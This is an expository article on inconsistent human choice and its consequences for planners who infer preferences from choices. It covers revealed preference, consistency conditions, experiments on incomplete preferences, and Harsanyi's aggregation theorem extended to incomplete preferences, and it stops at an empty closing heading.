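# Inconsistent human choice and the planners who rely on it: incomplete preferences, dynamic inconsistency, framing and menu effects

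## What consistent choice means and why a planner relies on it

In economics and decision theory, a person chooses consistently when one fixed ranking of the options could account for all their choices. Consistency matters most to those who decide for others. Officials and economists cannot observe directly what people want, so they infer it from what people choose, a method called revealed preference. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed the most radical version of the method, which defined preference by choice and dropped all reference to states of mind. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept the method. It works only if people's choices meet certain conditions, and experiments since the 1950s have found that they often don't.

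### From four menus to a utility function

A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion. In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean describes the choices that a person named Croft makes from four menus of snacks. From the menus with two snacks, Croft chooses Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over Lays crisps, and Jaffa Cakes over Lays crisps. From the menu with all three, he chooses Jaffa Cakes.

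Croft's choices from the three pairs let an observer rank the snacks, with Jaffa Cakes first, Kit Kats second and Lays last. Croft's choice from the fourth menu fits this ranking. The observer can then give each snack a number, say 3, 2 and 1, so that Croft always takes the available snack with the highest number. Such an assignment of numbers is called a utility function. For a longer list, Dean adds the options one at a time, giving each new option a number above those of the options it beats and below those of the options that beat it.

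Only the order of these numbers is meaningful. Croft's choices fit 100,000, −1 and −2 just as well, or 1, 0.9999 and 0.998. No experiment with menus like these could establish that Croft likes Kit Kats twice as much as Lays.

If Croft had taken the Lays over the Jaffa Cakes, the method would have failed, because his three choices would have run in a circle and no three numbers can be ordered that way. He would also have violated menu independence, whatever he took from the full menu. Menu independence requires that an option chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. In the circular case, every snack loses in one of its pairs, so whichever snack he chose from the full menu would be rejected in a smaller one. Dean's *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (2015) states that if a person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, menu independence alone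 guarantees that a ranking fits their choices. If the person may declare ties, a further condition is needed, that options which tie in a small menu are either both chosen or both rejected in a larger one.

But nobody observes every possible menu, since ten snacks make 1,023 menus and twenty make more than a million. An observer who saw only the three circular pairs would find no breach of menu independence, because none of those menus contains another, yet no ranking would fit the choices. With partial data, economists therefore look for the circles directly. To apply the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, they trace chains of choices in which a person took A when B was available, B when C was available, and so on. The data fail the test if a chain runs from A to an option that the person elsewhere took while rejecting A.

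### The five conditions

Completeness, like menu independence, is one of five conditions that a planner usually takes for granted. Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with two job offers, one in the city they love and one in the field they trained for, may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one job would settle the matter, but it does not. This is a preference gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some gaps close with reflection or better information, while others could close in several ways or not at all. Its example of a comparison that may have no answer is the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. A forced choice, meaning a question that doesn't allow the answer "I cannot rank these", hides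 the gap. Croft had to take something from each pair, so the observer's ranking would have been complete whether or not Croft could rank the options.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. In the textbook violation, someone who likes coffee without sugar faces 1,000 cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Neighbouring cups taste the same, so the drinker is indifferent between them but still clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The only difference she notices between boxes 1 and 2 is that box 1 has the better red ball. Between 2 and 3, she notices only that box 2 has the better green ball, and between 3 and 1, only that box 3 has the better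 blue ball. She therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. As in the coffee example, the cause is that her indifference is not transitive, since she can tell the first two red balls apart but finds each just as good as the third.

A person can violate menu independence just by being polite. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, adapt an example from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). At a dinner party, a fruit basket reaches Mr. Polite with one apple left, and he takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, he would have taken one. The extra apple reverses his choice between the first apple and nothing. This is a menu effect, a change in the choice between two options caused by adding or removing a third.

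Invariance to description requires people to make the same choice when the facts are the same, however they are worded. A shopper who buys mince labelled 80 per cent lean but refuses the same mince labelled 20 per cent fat violates this requirement. The label is a frame, a way of presenting the options that doesn't change them. Frames can also affect more serious decisions. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students judged realistic rape cases that depended on a DNA match. When the evidence was given in conditional probabilities, 45 per cent of the professionals and 55 per cent of the students found the defendant guilty. When the same evidence was given in natural frequencies (how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source), the figures fell to 32 and 33 per cent. The frequency frame was also plainly better,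 since 68 per cent of the professionals worked out the probability correctly with it, against 13 per cent with conditional probabilities.

The last condition is consistency over time. On Monday someone resolves to do their tax return on Saturday, but on Saturday they prefer to leave it another week, though they have learned nothing new. This is dynamic inconsistency, and its best-studied source is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything later. Economists usually express the condition through exponential discounting, in which each day of delay shrinks the value of a reward by the same factor δ, a number below 1. A choice between £100 in 30 days and £110 in 31 days is then a comparison of 100δ³⁰ with 110δ³¹. Dividing both by δ³⁰ leaves 100 against 110δ, the same comparison as £100 today against £110 tomorrow. A person who would wait the extra day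 when the rewards are a month off, but takes the £100 when the time comes, does not discount exponentially.

### What a planner does with the ranking

A planner is a person or machine that decides for others using a model of their preferences built from their choices. It may be a government weighing a subsidy for retirement saving against a tax cut, an economist estimating whether a policy left people better off, or an algorithm that selects films for subscribers based on what they have watched. Each planner first infers what each person prefers, then combines the results into one decision.

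The second step needs more information than the first provides. Suppose Croft has a neighbour who ranks the snacks in the opposite order, and a planner must buy a single kind for both. If the planner scores each person's snacks 3, 2 and 1 and adds the scores, every snack gets 4. If the planner instead gives Croft's snacks 100,000, −1 and −2, which fit the same ranking equally well, Jaffa Cakes get 100,001 and the other two get 1 each, though neither person's choices have changed. Choices between lotteries can show how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other, but they do not establish a common unit for comparing two people. Planners therefore either use an outside unit, such as money in cost-benefit analysis, or take a vote using only the order in which each person ranks the options.

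### How a fault reaches the decision

Sometimes the planner reproduces the inconsistency in a person's preferences. An agent who buys ornaments for the shopper and faithfully follows her pairwise preferences will swap box 2 for box 1, then box 1 for box 3, then box 3 for box 2, and never settle. If each swap costs a small fee that she is willing to pay, she becomes a money pump, meaning that a series of trades, each acceptable to her, leaves her worse off by her own ranking. Whether traders actually exploit people this way is a separate empirical question.

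A planner can also mistake an inconsistency for a preference. The caterer who sees Mr. Polite pass up the apple may conclude that he dislikes apples and stop ordering them. The format of a question can mislead a planner in the same way. Take a choice between 14 for certain and an even chance of 30. An experimenter can ask people to pick one, or ask what sure sum the gamble is worth to them and check whether it exceeds 14. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people commonly look more risk averse when they choose than when they state valuations. A financial adviser who relied on choices would put a client into safer assets than one who relied on valuations, and each would believe they were following the client's own taste for risk. Someone who ranks two options one way when choosing and the other way when pricing them shows a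 preference reversal.

Even choices that break no condition can mislead a planner about what a person prefers. Dean gives the example of a buyer in a large wine shop, who has almost certainly missed their favourite bottle because they have not looked at every shelf. He concludes that "chosen" and "preferred" are not the same by definition. The link between them is a claim about how people choose, which can be false.

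The third route needs no inconsistent person at all, because the planner creates the fault by combining people. Suppose three people rank the snacks as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Jaffa Cakes | Kit Kat | Lays |
| Ben | Kit Kat | Lays | Jaffa Cakes |
| Cal | Lays | Jaffa Cakes | Kit Kat |

Each of them satisfies every condition. But Ann and Cal outvote Ben for Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats, Ann and Ben outvote Cal for Kit Kats over Lays, and Ben and Cal outvote Ann for Lays over Jaffa Cakes. A planner who follows the majority therefore makes circular choices like those of the ornament shopper, whose three colours act like three voters. The problem extends well beyond majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking can meet a short list of modest requirements.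 Sen extended Arrow's theorem without requiring the group's choices to be consistent with one another, so a planner who gives up on collective consistency still faces much of the same problem.

### Whether a breach is a mistake

Mr. Polite breaks menu independence, but it would be odd to call his choice a mistake. Sen concludes more generally that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values. Arkes and colleagues add that an inconsistent pattern of behaviour can come from a consistent strategy. For example, Mr. Polite may always follow the rule of leaving the last item until everyone else has had one. In other cases, the chooser learns something from the menu. A guest who would stay for tea might hurry home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the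 host from the offer.

A defender of the conditions can answer that the observer has described the options badly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the inconsistency disappears once the observer lists them separately. Dold, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Process, rationality and human wellbeing*, report that the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli defends the standard conditions partly in this way. Redescribing the options works for the apple, but it needs limits. If an observer may redescribe every option by the menu it came from, no option appears on two menus and nobody can break the condition. Someone has to judge which features of a menu matter to the person choosing, and as Sen said, that requires knowing what the person values.

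Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent "true" preferences which their biases obscure, and they try to recover those preferences from observed choices. Critics call this approach preference purification. Adam Oliver, whose argument Dold and colleagues summarise, thinks economists are often wrong to attribute inconsistent choices to error. Planners cannot know all the desires behind a choice, and a person who makes two conflicting choices may stand by both.

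*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) counts a violation of a rule of consistent choice as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding what the rule and their own choices imply. Participants first said which of six rules they wanted their choices to follow, knowing that a rule they accepted might later be used to choose for them with real money at stake. They then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Afterwards they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, and could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave things as they were. Participants accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time, and accepted reversed versions, included to catch people who agree with anything, about 10 per cent of the time. Participants who wanted to follow a rule were no better at following it than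 those who did not. When they saw a conflict, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In just over a third of cases they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, which is hard to explain if those choices were simply slips.

Pooling the six rules also concealed large differences between them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that people corrected breaches of the genuine rules more than breaches of the reversed ones only for transitivity and menu independence. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the menu independence result, with smaller effects. The other four rules concern lotteries or repeated choices, and Bayle and colleagues suspect that several are hard to grasp, so a participant who left a breach alone may not have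 recognised it. Conversely, a person who has just had a rule explained to them may correct a choice they would otherwise have defended, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main experimental methods in this field as involving some "education" or "preaching".

This evidence supports treating many breaches of transitivity and menu independence as mistakes by the chooser's own standards. It does not cover the other three conditions, because none of the six rules concerned wording, plans that change over time or completeness. The design could not have tested completeness anyway, because Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded whichever lottery a participant picked as the preferred one and, as they acknowledge, could not identify indifference. A participant who had no ranking would have looked the same as one who did.

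## The experiment that let people decline to rank gambles

Almost every choice experiment, including Nielsen and Rehbeck's, forces participants to pick an option, so researchers cannot tell from a choice whether the participant prefers that option, is indifferent or has a preference gap. Asking the same question again does not settle this, because a person who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday may have a preference gap, be indifferent, have changed their mind or have clicked the wrong button.

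Even a long record of choices can leave the question open. An economist who assumes complete preferences can infer that a shopper who takes A from a menu finds A at least as good as everything else on it. Without that assumption, the economist can infer only that the shopper found nothing on the menu better than A. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* that testing whether choices fit some incomplete ranking is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

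An experimenter who adds an "I don't know" button must decide how to pay the people who press it. If a coin toss decides for them, people who like leaving things to chance will press it too. If those who press it still have to pick an option, they have little reason to use the button carefully. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) avoided both problems by paying participants according to a prediction of what they would choose elsewhere.

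### Payment by prediction

Online participants compared gambles on a dictionary's word of the day. One gamble paid $14 if the Merriam-Webster word three days later was not a verb, and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 and $11 in those cases. Participants compared each of these two reference gambles with the same 25 gambles, for a total of 50 comparisons. In the free version, a participant could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The forced version repeated the 50 comparisons and allowed only the first two answers. Some participants saw the free version first, and others saw the forced version first.

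The forced version paid participants the usual way, with one of the gambles they had picked. For the free version, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm, in effect a planner, would learn from their rankings which gambles they liked and then choose for them in a decision they never saw. The algorithm would ignore every "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to state any clear preference and to skip when they had none, since a guess might mislead the algorithm. In one variant, the algorithm estimated each participant's risk aversion, predicted whether they would choose a gamble paying $14 or $2 over one paying $9 or $5, and gave them the gamble it predicted.

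The incentives to answer truthfully were imperfect. Participants learned little about the algorithm unless they clicked for details, and Nielsen and Rigotti concede that someone with odd beliefs about it could have gained by misreporting. When they showed the details to another 166 participants, 31 per cent declared a gap, compared with 41 per cent without them. The difference was just short of conventional statistical significance. However, participants gave almost identical answers under two very different algorithms.

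### What people declined to rank

Over 1,300 people took part across all versions, 639 of them in the main sample. In that sample, 39 per cent of participants declared at least one gap, and those who did averaged just 3.3 gaps in 50 comparisons. Across the whole main sample, participants declared gaps in only about 3 per cent of comparisons.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93 per cent called the two equal and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Ties mostly involved gambles with similar payoffs, and gaps mostly involved gambles with very different ones. The gaps were also largely consistent with participants' other rankings. If someone cannot rank gamble X against a reference gamble, they should not prefer the reference to a gamble that pays more than X whatever the word turns out to be.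 Roughly four in five of the relevant rankings obeyed this rule and its mirror image.

Participants called two gambles equal more often than they said they could not rank them, which is puzzling because exact ties should be rare. Some may have called gambles equal when they could not rank them, in which case the 3 per cent figure is too low.

In a further treatment with 200 new participants, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When two gambles both paid $14 for a non-verb but unknown amounts, x and y, for a verb, 36 per cent of participants could not rank them. For two pairs whose payoffs were long arithmetic expressions in x and y, about half could not. Overall, 76 per cent declared at least one gap. These results largely dispel the worry that people avoided the "I don't know" button because they distrusted it. They are weaker evidence that complicated choices in ordinary life produce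 more gaps, because these participants did not know what the gambles would pay, whereas someone choosing between two insurance policies can at least read both.

### Unsettled probabilities and unsettled tastes

Someone may be unable to rank two gambles because they have no settled view of the odds. Truman Bewley's model represents such a person with one utility function, u, and a set of probabilities, Π. If π is the probability of a verb, the person finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q only when

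πu(p if verb) + (1 − π)u(p if not) ≥ πu(q if verb) + (1 − π)u(q if not)

for every π in Π. Suppose someone cares only about average winnings and puts the probability of a verb somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.3, the gamble paying $14 and $2 is worth $10.40 on average and the one paying $9 and $11 is worth $9.60. At 0.4, they are worth $9.20 and $9.80. The order changes within the range, so the person has a gap. If Π contains a single probability, the gap disappears and the model becomes ordinary expected utility.

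Robert Aumann's model, published in 1962, instead has one probability and a set of utility functions. The person prefers a gamble only if it has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose a person torn between two attitudes to risk is choosing between $9 for sure and an even chance of $20 or nothing. Under u(x) = x, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 10 against 9 for the sure money. Under the more cautious u(x) = √x, the sure money is better, with a utility of 3 against half of √20, about 2.24, for the gamble.

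If the sure sum rises to $9.50, the gamble still has the higher expected utility under u(x) = x (10 against 9.5), and the sure sum still has the higher expected utility under the square root (about 3.08 against 2.24). Someone who was indifferent between $9 and the gamble would take the $9.50, just as a slightly higher salary would settle the choice between two equally good job offers. Checking whether a small improvement settles the choice is called the small-improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) applies it to two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. A person may prefer neither bundle and still not be indifferent between them.

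The improvement has to be small relative to the gap between the two functions' valuations of the gamble. The gamble is worth a sure $5 under the square root and a sure $10 under u(x) = x, so the two functions disagree about whether the gamble is better than any sure sum in between. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, use this range to measure how incomplete a person's tastes are. Here the gap is $5 wide, and both functions rank a sure $10.50 above the gamble.

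A person can also fail the test without having a gap in their preferences, because they cannot sense small differences. Suppose the coffee drinker with the 1,000 cups can taste a difference of eleven grains of sugar but not of six. A cup with 15 grains tastes the same to them as one with 20. If the second cup is improved to 9 grains, the drinker prefers it to the old one but still cannot tell it from the cup with 15. The drinker fails the test only because their indifference isn't transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions of rationality under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness.

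Awkwardly, Aumann's approach also lets a person prefer a gamble to what they have without preferring any of its outcomes. Suppose one utility function values an apple at three oranges, and another values an orange at three apples. A person who holds both cannot rank their present fruit against a swap that gains four apples and loses two oranges, or against one that gains four oranges and loses two apples. But a coin toss between the swaps gains an apple and an orange on average, so both functions favour it and the person prefers it to what they have. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) uses a similar example to introduce a general conflict. If someone's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, they cannot both avoid such cases and obey the independence axiom, the rule that mixing two options with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged.

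Nielsen and Rigotti tried to find out which kind of gap their participants had. At the end of the experiment, 47 per cent said they were unsure how likely a verb was. Of these, 43 per cent had declared a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. They then told about 300 new participants the exact probability, and 37 per cent still declared a gap. Uncertainty about the odds therefore explains little, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most gaps came from unsettled attitudes to risk. A planner would do such people little good by giving them more information about the odds.

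### What forced answers add

Answers were less coherent in the forced version, where 4.0 per cent of choices violated transitivity. In the free version, 1.7 per cent of strict rankings did, or 3.3 per cent if ties are included.

Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of the forced violations to gaps and indifference, because 29 per cent of those violations involved a pair that the same participant had left unranked or called equal in the free version. But 22 per cent of the comparisons that broke no rule also involved such a pair. Most of the 29 per cent could therefore be coincidence, and gaps and indifference probably explain much less than a third of the violations.

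When participants had ranked one gamble strictly above another in the free version, they chose the lower-ranked one in the forced version 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call these reversals "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. By this measure, 95 per cent of participants had at least one hidden gap in their preferences, and only 2 per cent had neither a hidden gap nor a declared one.

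However, a small amount of noise would produce almost the same number. Each participant gave about 45 strict rankings that they could later contradict, so if they contradicted only 6 per cent of them at random, about 94 per cent of participants would do so at least once. Noise could account for the full 14 per cent if people made mistakes in about 7.5 per cent of their answers in each version. Participants made errors on that scale when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, so that no gap was possible. They ranked that gamble higher only 89 per cent of the time.

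Some evidence suggests that the reversals were not all random slips. Participants reversed themselves most often on the same comparisons where others most often declared a gap, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. Equal carelessness on every comparison would not produce that pattern. But near-ties could, because people slip more often when two gambles are almost equally good and may be more inclined to skip such questions. Even gambles with very different payoffs can be almost equal in value to the person choosing. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish gaps from choices with a random element.

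Among participants who had declared a gap, 94 per cent also contradicted themselves, about the same as the 95 per cent in the whole sample. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that these people had further gaps they were unaware of, but noise affecting everyone equally would produce the same result. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959, in a passage that *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes, that an observer who reads every inconsistency as indifference will find indifference everywhere, and the same is true of an observer who reads every inconsistency as a gap. Almost nobody's answers were perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't establish how many people had a gap they did not declare. The small-improvement test could help, because adding a dollar to one gamble in each contradictory pair should resolve near-ties, while wide gaps should continue to produce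 contradictions.

### Other ways of catching a gap

An older experiment tested for gaps in people's preferences without asking them to report any. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had participants choose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and paid them €15 if the ball drawn was the colour they had picked. Participants knew the mix in Urn A but not in Urn B. Over 21 decisions, Urn A went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while Urn B stayed the same. In each decision, participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

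Someone who bets on red and thinks Urn B holds 40 red balls should be indifferent only once, when Urn A also holds 40. Someone who thinks Urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 60 cannot rank the urns when Urn A's number is between those limits, and may choose the random device in all of those decisions. About half of the participants chose it more than once. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a safe payment, hardly anyone did, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

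It is harder to rule out that participants liked the random device itself. Someone with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds may welcome a coin toss between the urns, because it spreads the risk. Cettolin and Riedl therefore narrowed one of their claims in the 2019 journal version of the study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. They reported that half of the participants contradicted models that assume both complete preferences and certainty independence, a condition on mixing options with a sure outcome. They also designed a second experiment to separate the two assumptions. According to Karni and Vierø, about half of the participants chose the random mixture repeatedly but sometimes refused to pay to keep it, which suggests that they did not value it for its own sake. Nielsen and Rigotti summarise the study more cautiously, as showing that gaps in preferences explain some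 people's use of the random device while others like to randomise.

The two experiments also suggest different causes. Cettolin and Riedl's pattern almost disappeared when participants knew the odds, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti found nearly as many people with gaps when the odds were stated as when they weren't. The tasks may explain the difference. A gamble with known odds is easy to compare with a sure sum, whereas Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had 50 chances to declare a gap between two gambles.

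Cettolin and Riedl's "indifferent" button also doesn't distinguish a missing preference from a tie. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 participants tick as many gift cards as they liked from each menu. Those who ticked every card could receive any of them at random. Those who ticked only some, and later wanted one they had left out, lost part of a cash payment. Ticking everything therefore made sense for people who were content with any of the cards. Participants ticked both cards in 16 per cent of two-card menus. Of the 100 participants whose choices came close to fitting a ranking, 83 per cent had at least one tie in that ranking.

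But a participant who could not rank two cards had no way to say so, and might also have ticked both. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combines the forced-choice design with a free-choice treatment in which participants may also decline to choose. Participants who are indifferent can then tick both options, while those who cannot rank them can choose neither.

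Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences vary widely with the method. In the earlier work that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10 per cent of participants showed indecision when the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know". When participants could pay a small sum to put off choosing between headsets, 35 per cent did so, and their choices were more coherent than those of people who had to choose at once. When participants had to answer but could mark themselves as unsure, 87 per cent did so at least once.

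### Whether there is a ranking to find

None of these methods can show whether a person with a gap has no ranking or has one they haven't discovered. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He identified such pairs by the small-improvement test, in which one option can be made slightly better without becoming better than the other. For example, a career in law and a career as a clarinettist may be incommensurable, in which case a somewhat better law career would still not be better than the one in music. Raz also thought that in some cases refusing to compare is part of valuing a thing properly, so that someone who would put a price on a friendship hasn't understood what friendship is.

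Ruth Chang agrees that "better", "worse" and "equal" can all fail to apply to two things, but argues that the two can still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, from the bad one up to Michelangelo. She argues that such a small difference cannot make Mozart comparable with one sculptor but not the next, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

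Sceptics reply that people who cannot choose between law and music don't know which is better for them. On this view, the small-improvement test shows only how unsure they are. If they think law could be better or worse than music by the equivalent of £5,000 a year, a £500 rise should not settle the matter, even though one career is in fact better. More experience or reflection could show them which.

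Nielsen and Rigotti's data fit either view. Their button was worded as ignorance ("I don't know how I rank"), but someone with no ranking to know could also have pressed it honestly. Of those who pressed it, 75 per cent later said they hadn't known which gamble they preferred, and 17 per cent that they hadn't known how to compare them. The choice of gambles matters more than this ambiguity. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler argues that incomparability arises in choices between goods that do not supply different amounts of one common benefit. He denies that gaps in a person's preferences make them irrational, though critics claim that such gaps expose people to money pumps. Gambles that pay only in dollars are about as unlike the choices Mandler describes as possible. The 3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to choices about careers or medical treatments, such as Karni and Vierø's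 example of a patient choosing between 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and 15 more years at 90 per cent.

### Recording a forced answer as a preference

For simple gambles, a planner that records forced answers as preferences may do little harm. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced questions approximate people's tastes relatively well there, because gaps are uncommon. With harder choices, the planner can go wrong even when the answers look consistent. Suppose the person who was torn between u(x) = x and √x settles every forced choice cautiously, by following the square root. A planner that sees only these answers will find a perfectly consistent, very cautious person. Since the gamble is worth only $5 under the square root, the planner would swap it for a sure $6, giving up $4 of the person's average winnings to satisfy a preference the person never had.

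If the person instead answers each question at random, the planner may mistake the mixture of answers for indifference. It will then expect a small bonus to sway everyone, as an extra 50 cents would if $9 and the gamble were equal in value to them. But someone who cannot rank the two options may still be undecided after the bonus, and may also keep whatever they already have. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that rational choice with incomplete preferences can account for a good deal of this attachment to the status quo, so a planner should not assume that people who keep what they have prefer it.

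A planner can avoid these errors by letting people skip questions and leaving the skipped ones out of its estimates. If it has only forced choices, it can still stop assuming that everyone has a complete ranking. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, and show how aggregate data place bounds on both. They apply the method to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio. A planner that allows for incomplete preferences will sometimes have no recommendation to make. For the person who values the gamble at anything from $5 to $10, it could recommend the gamble over a sure $4 and a sure $11 over the gamble, but it would have to let them choose between the gamble and a sure $9.

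## Adding up the preferences of people who cannot rank

A planner who decides for several people has to combine their preferences, but a person who cannot rank two options has no definite preference between them for the planner to use. The best-known argument about how to combine preferences, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, assumes that everyone can rank all the options.

### Harsanyi's theorem

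Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that every person maximises expected utility, which means ranking gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. He assumed that the planner does the same with a utility function of its own, and that the planner respects unanimity: when everyone finds one option at least as good as another, so does the planner. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

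u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

None of the weights θ is negative, and the constant γ does not affect the ranking.

A two-person case shows why the planner has to add people's utilities. Suppose outcome A gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, B gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, C gives each of them 1, and D gives each of them 0. A coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected utility of ½, and so does a coin toss between C and D. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two tosses, so the planner must be indifferent too. If the planner's own utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D, its utility for C must be 3, the sum of its utilities for A and B.

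This planner counts Ann's utility twice as heavily as Bob's. Harsanyi's assumptions allow that because they leave open both the weights and what the utility numbers mean. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen argued that the theorem was hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the philosopher John Broome's "standard objection" that numbers representing someone's preferences need not measure their well-being.

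### One couple, two flats

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person has a single utility function, which requires complete preferences. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops completeness but keeps the other standard conditions on preferences over gambles. Each person may then have a set of utility functions, as in Aumann's model, and prefers one gamble to another only if all the functions agree. Harsanyi's formula therefore has no single u to add for someone who cannot rank some gambles.

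Suppose a housing officer must place Ann and Bob, a couple, in one of two flats. Flat x has a garden and flat y is near Ann's sister. Ann has not settled which matters more to her, and Bob mildly prefers x. The officer gives their preferences equal weight.

| | Flat x | Flat y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, if the garden matters more | 1 | 0 |
| Ann, if her sister matters more | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0 |

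If Ann has to tick one flat on the form, the officer may record whichever utility function fits her tick. If she ticks x, the totals are 1.2 for x and 0 for y. If she ticks y, they are 0.2 for x and 1 for y. Ann's tick decides for both of them, though she might have ticked the other box a day earlier. The method always produces an answer, and the flat Ann ticks is the best one by one of her own utility functions. But Bob, who has the only settled preference in the household, has no influence on the result.

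The officer could instead treat Ann as indifferent and give her 0.5 for each flat. The totals are then 0.7 for x and 0.5 for y, so Bob's preference determines the choice, and it would do so even if it were a hundred times weaker. Choosing x seems reasonable, since Bob wants it and Ann has not said that she would rather have y. But if her sister turns out to matter more to her, Ann loses five times as much as Bob gains.

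Treating Ann as indifferent also creates preferences she doesn't have. Suppose the landlord gives flat y a new kitchen, which adds 0.3 to its value under both of her utility functions but doesn't matter to Bob. Ann still cannot rank the flats, as in the small-improvement test. But the officer now assigns her 0.8 for y and 0.5 for x, and moves the couple to y against Bob's wishes.

The officer's remaining option is to leave Ann's preferences incomplete and calculate both totals. Flat x wins by 1.2 to 0 if the garden matters more to Ann, and flat y wins by 1 to 0.2 if her sister does, so the officer cannot rank them. A stronger preference from Bob could still settle the matter. If he valued x at 1.2, it would win in both cases, by 2.2 to 0 and by 1.2 to 1. Calculating both totals also makes sense when the officer lacks information. Danan and colleagues point out that people may have complete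 preferences that an observer can identify only in part. The set of utility functions then represents what the observer doesn't know, and the officer can ask Ann more questions. If Ann herself has no ranking, more questions may not help, and the officer still has to choose a flat for the couple.

### A set of weighted sums

Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem by giving the planner a set of utility functions too. Under a mild technical condition, they prove that the planner respects unanimity exactly when every function in its set is a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's formula, with each person's u taken from that person's own set. The officer who keeps Ann's gap has at least two such sums, one for each of Ann's rows in the table.

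The theorem leaves planners much freedom. A planner may rank every option even if nobody else does, by picking one utility function for each person. A planner may also decline to rank options that everyone else can rank, by keeping several sets of weights. In the extreme case, the planner ranks two options only when everyone agrees about them. The weights can also depend on the utility function. The officer would still respect unanimity if he gave Ann a weight of three quarters when assuming that the garden matters more than her sister, and one quarter when assuming the reverse.

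All three ways of handling Ann's gap therefore pass the test. Recording her tick uses one of her functions, treating her as indifferent uses their average, and keeping the gap uses both. If Ann and Bob agree that one option is at least as good as another, an officer using any of these methods will agree with them. Unanimity has no bearing on the choice between x and y, because Ann does not find either flat at least as good as the other.

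### Respecting people who reserve judgment

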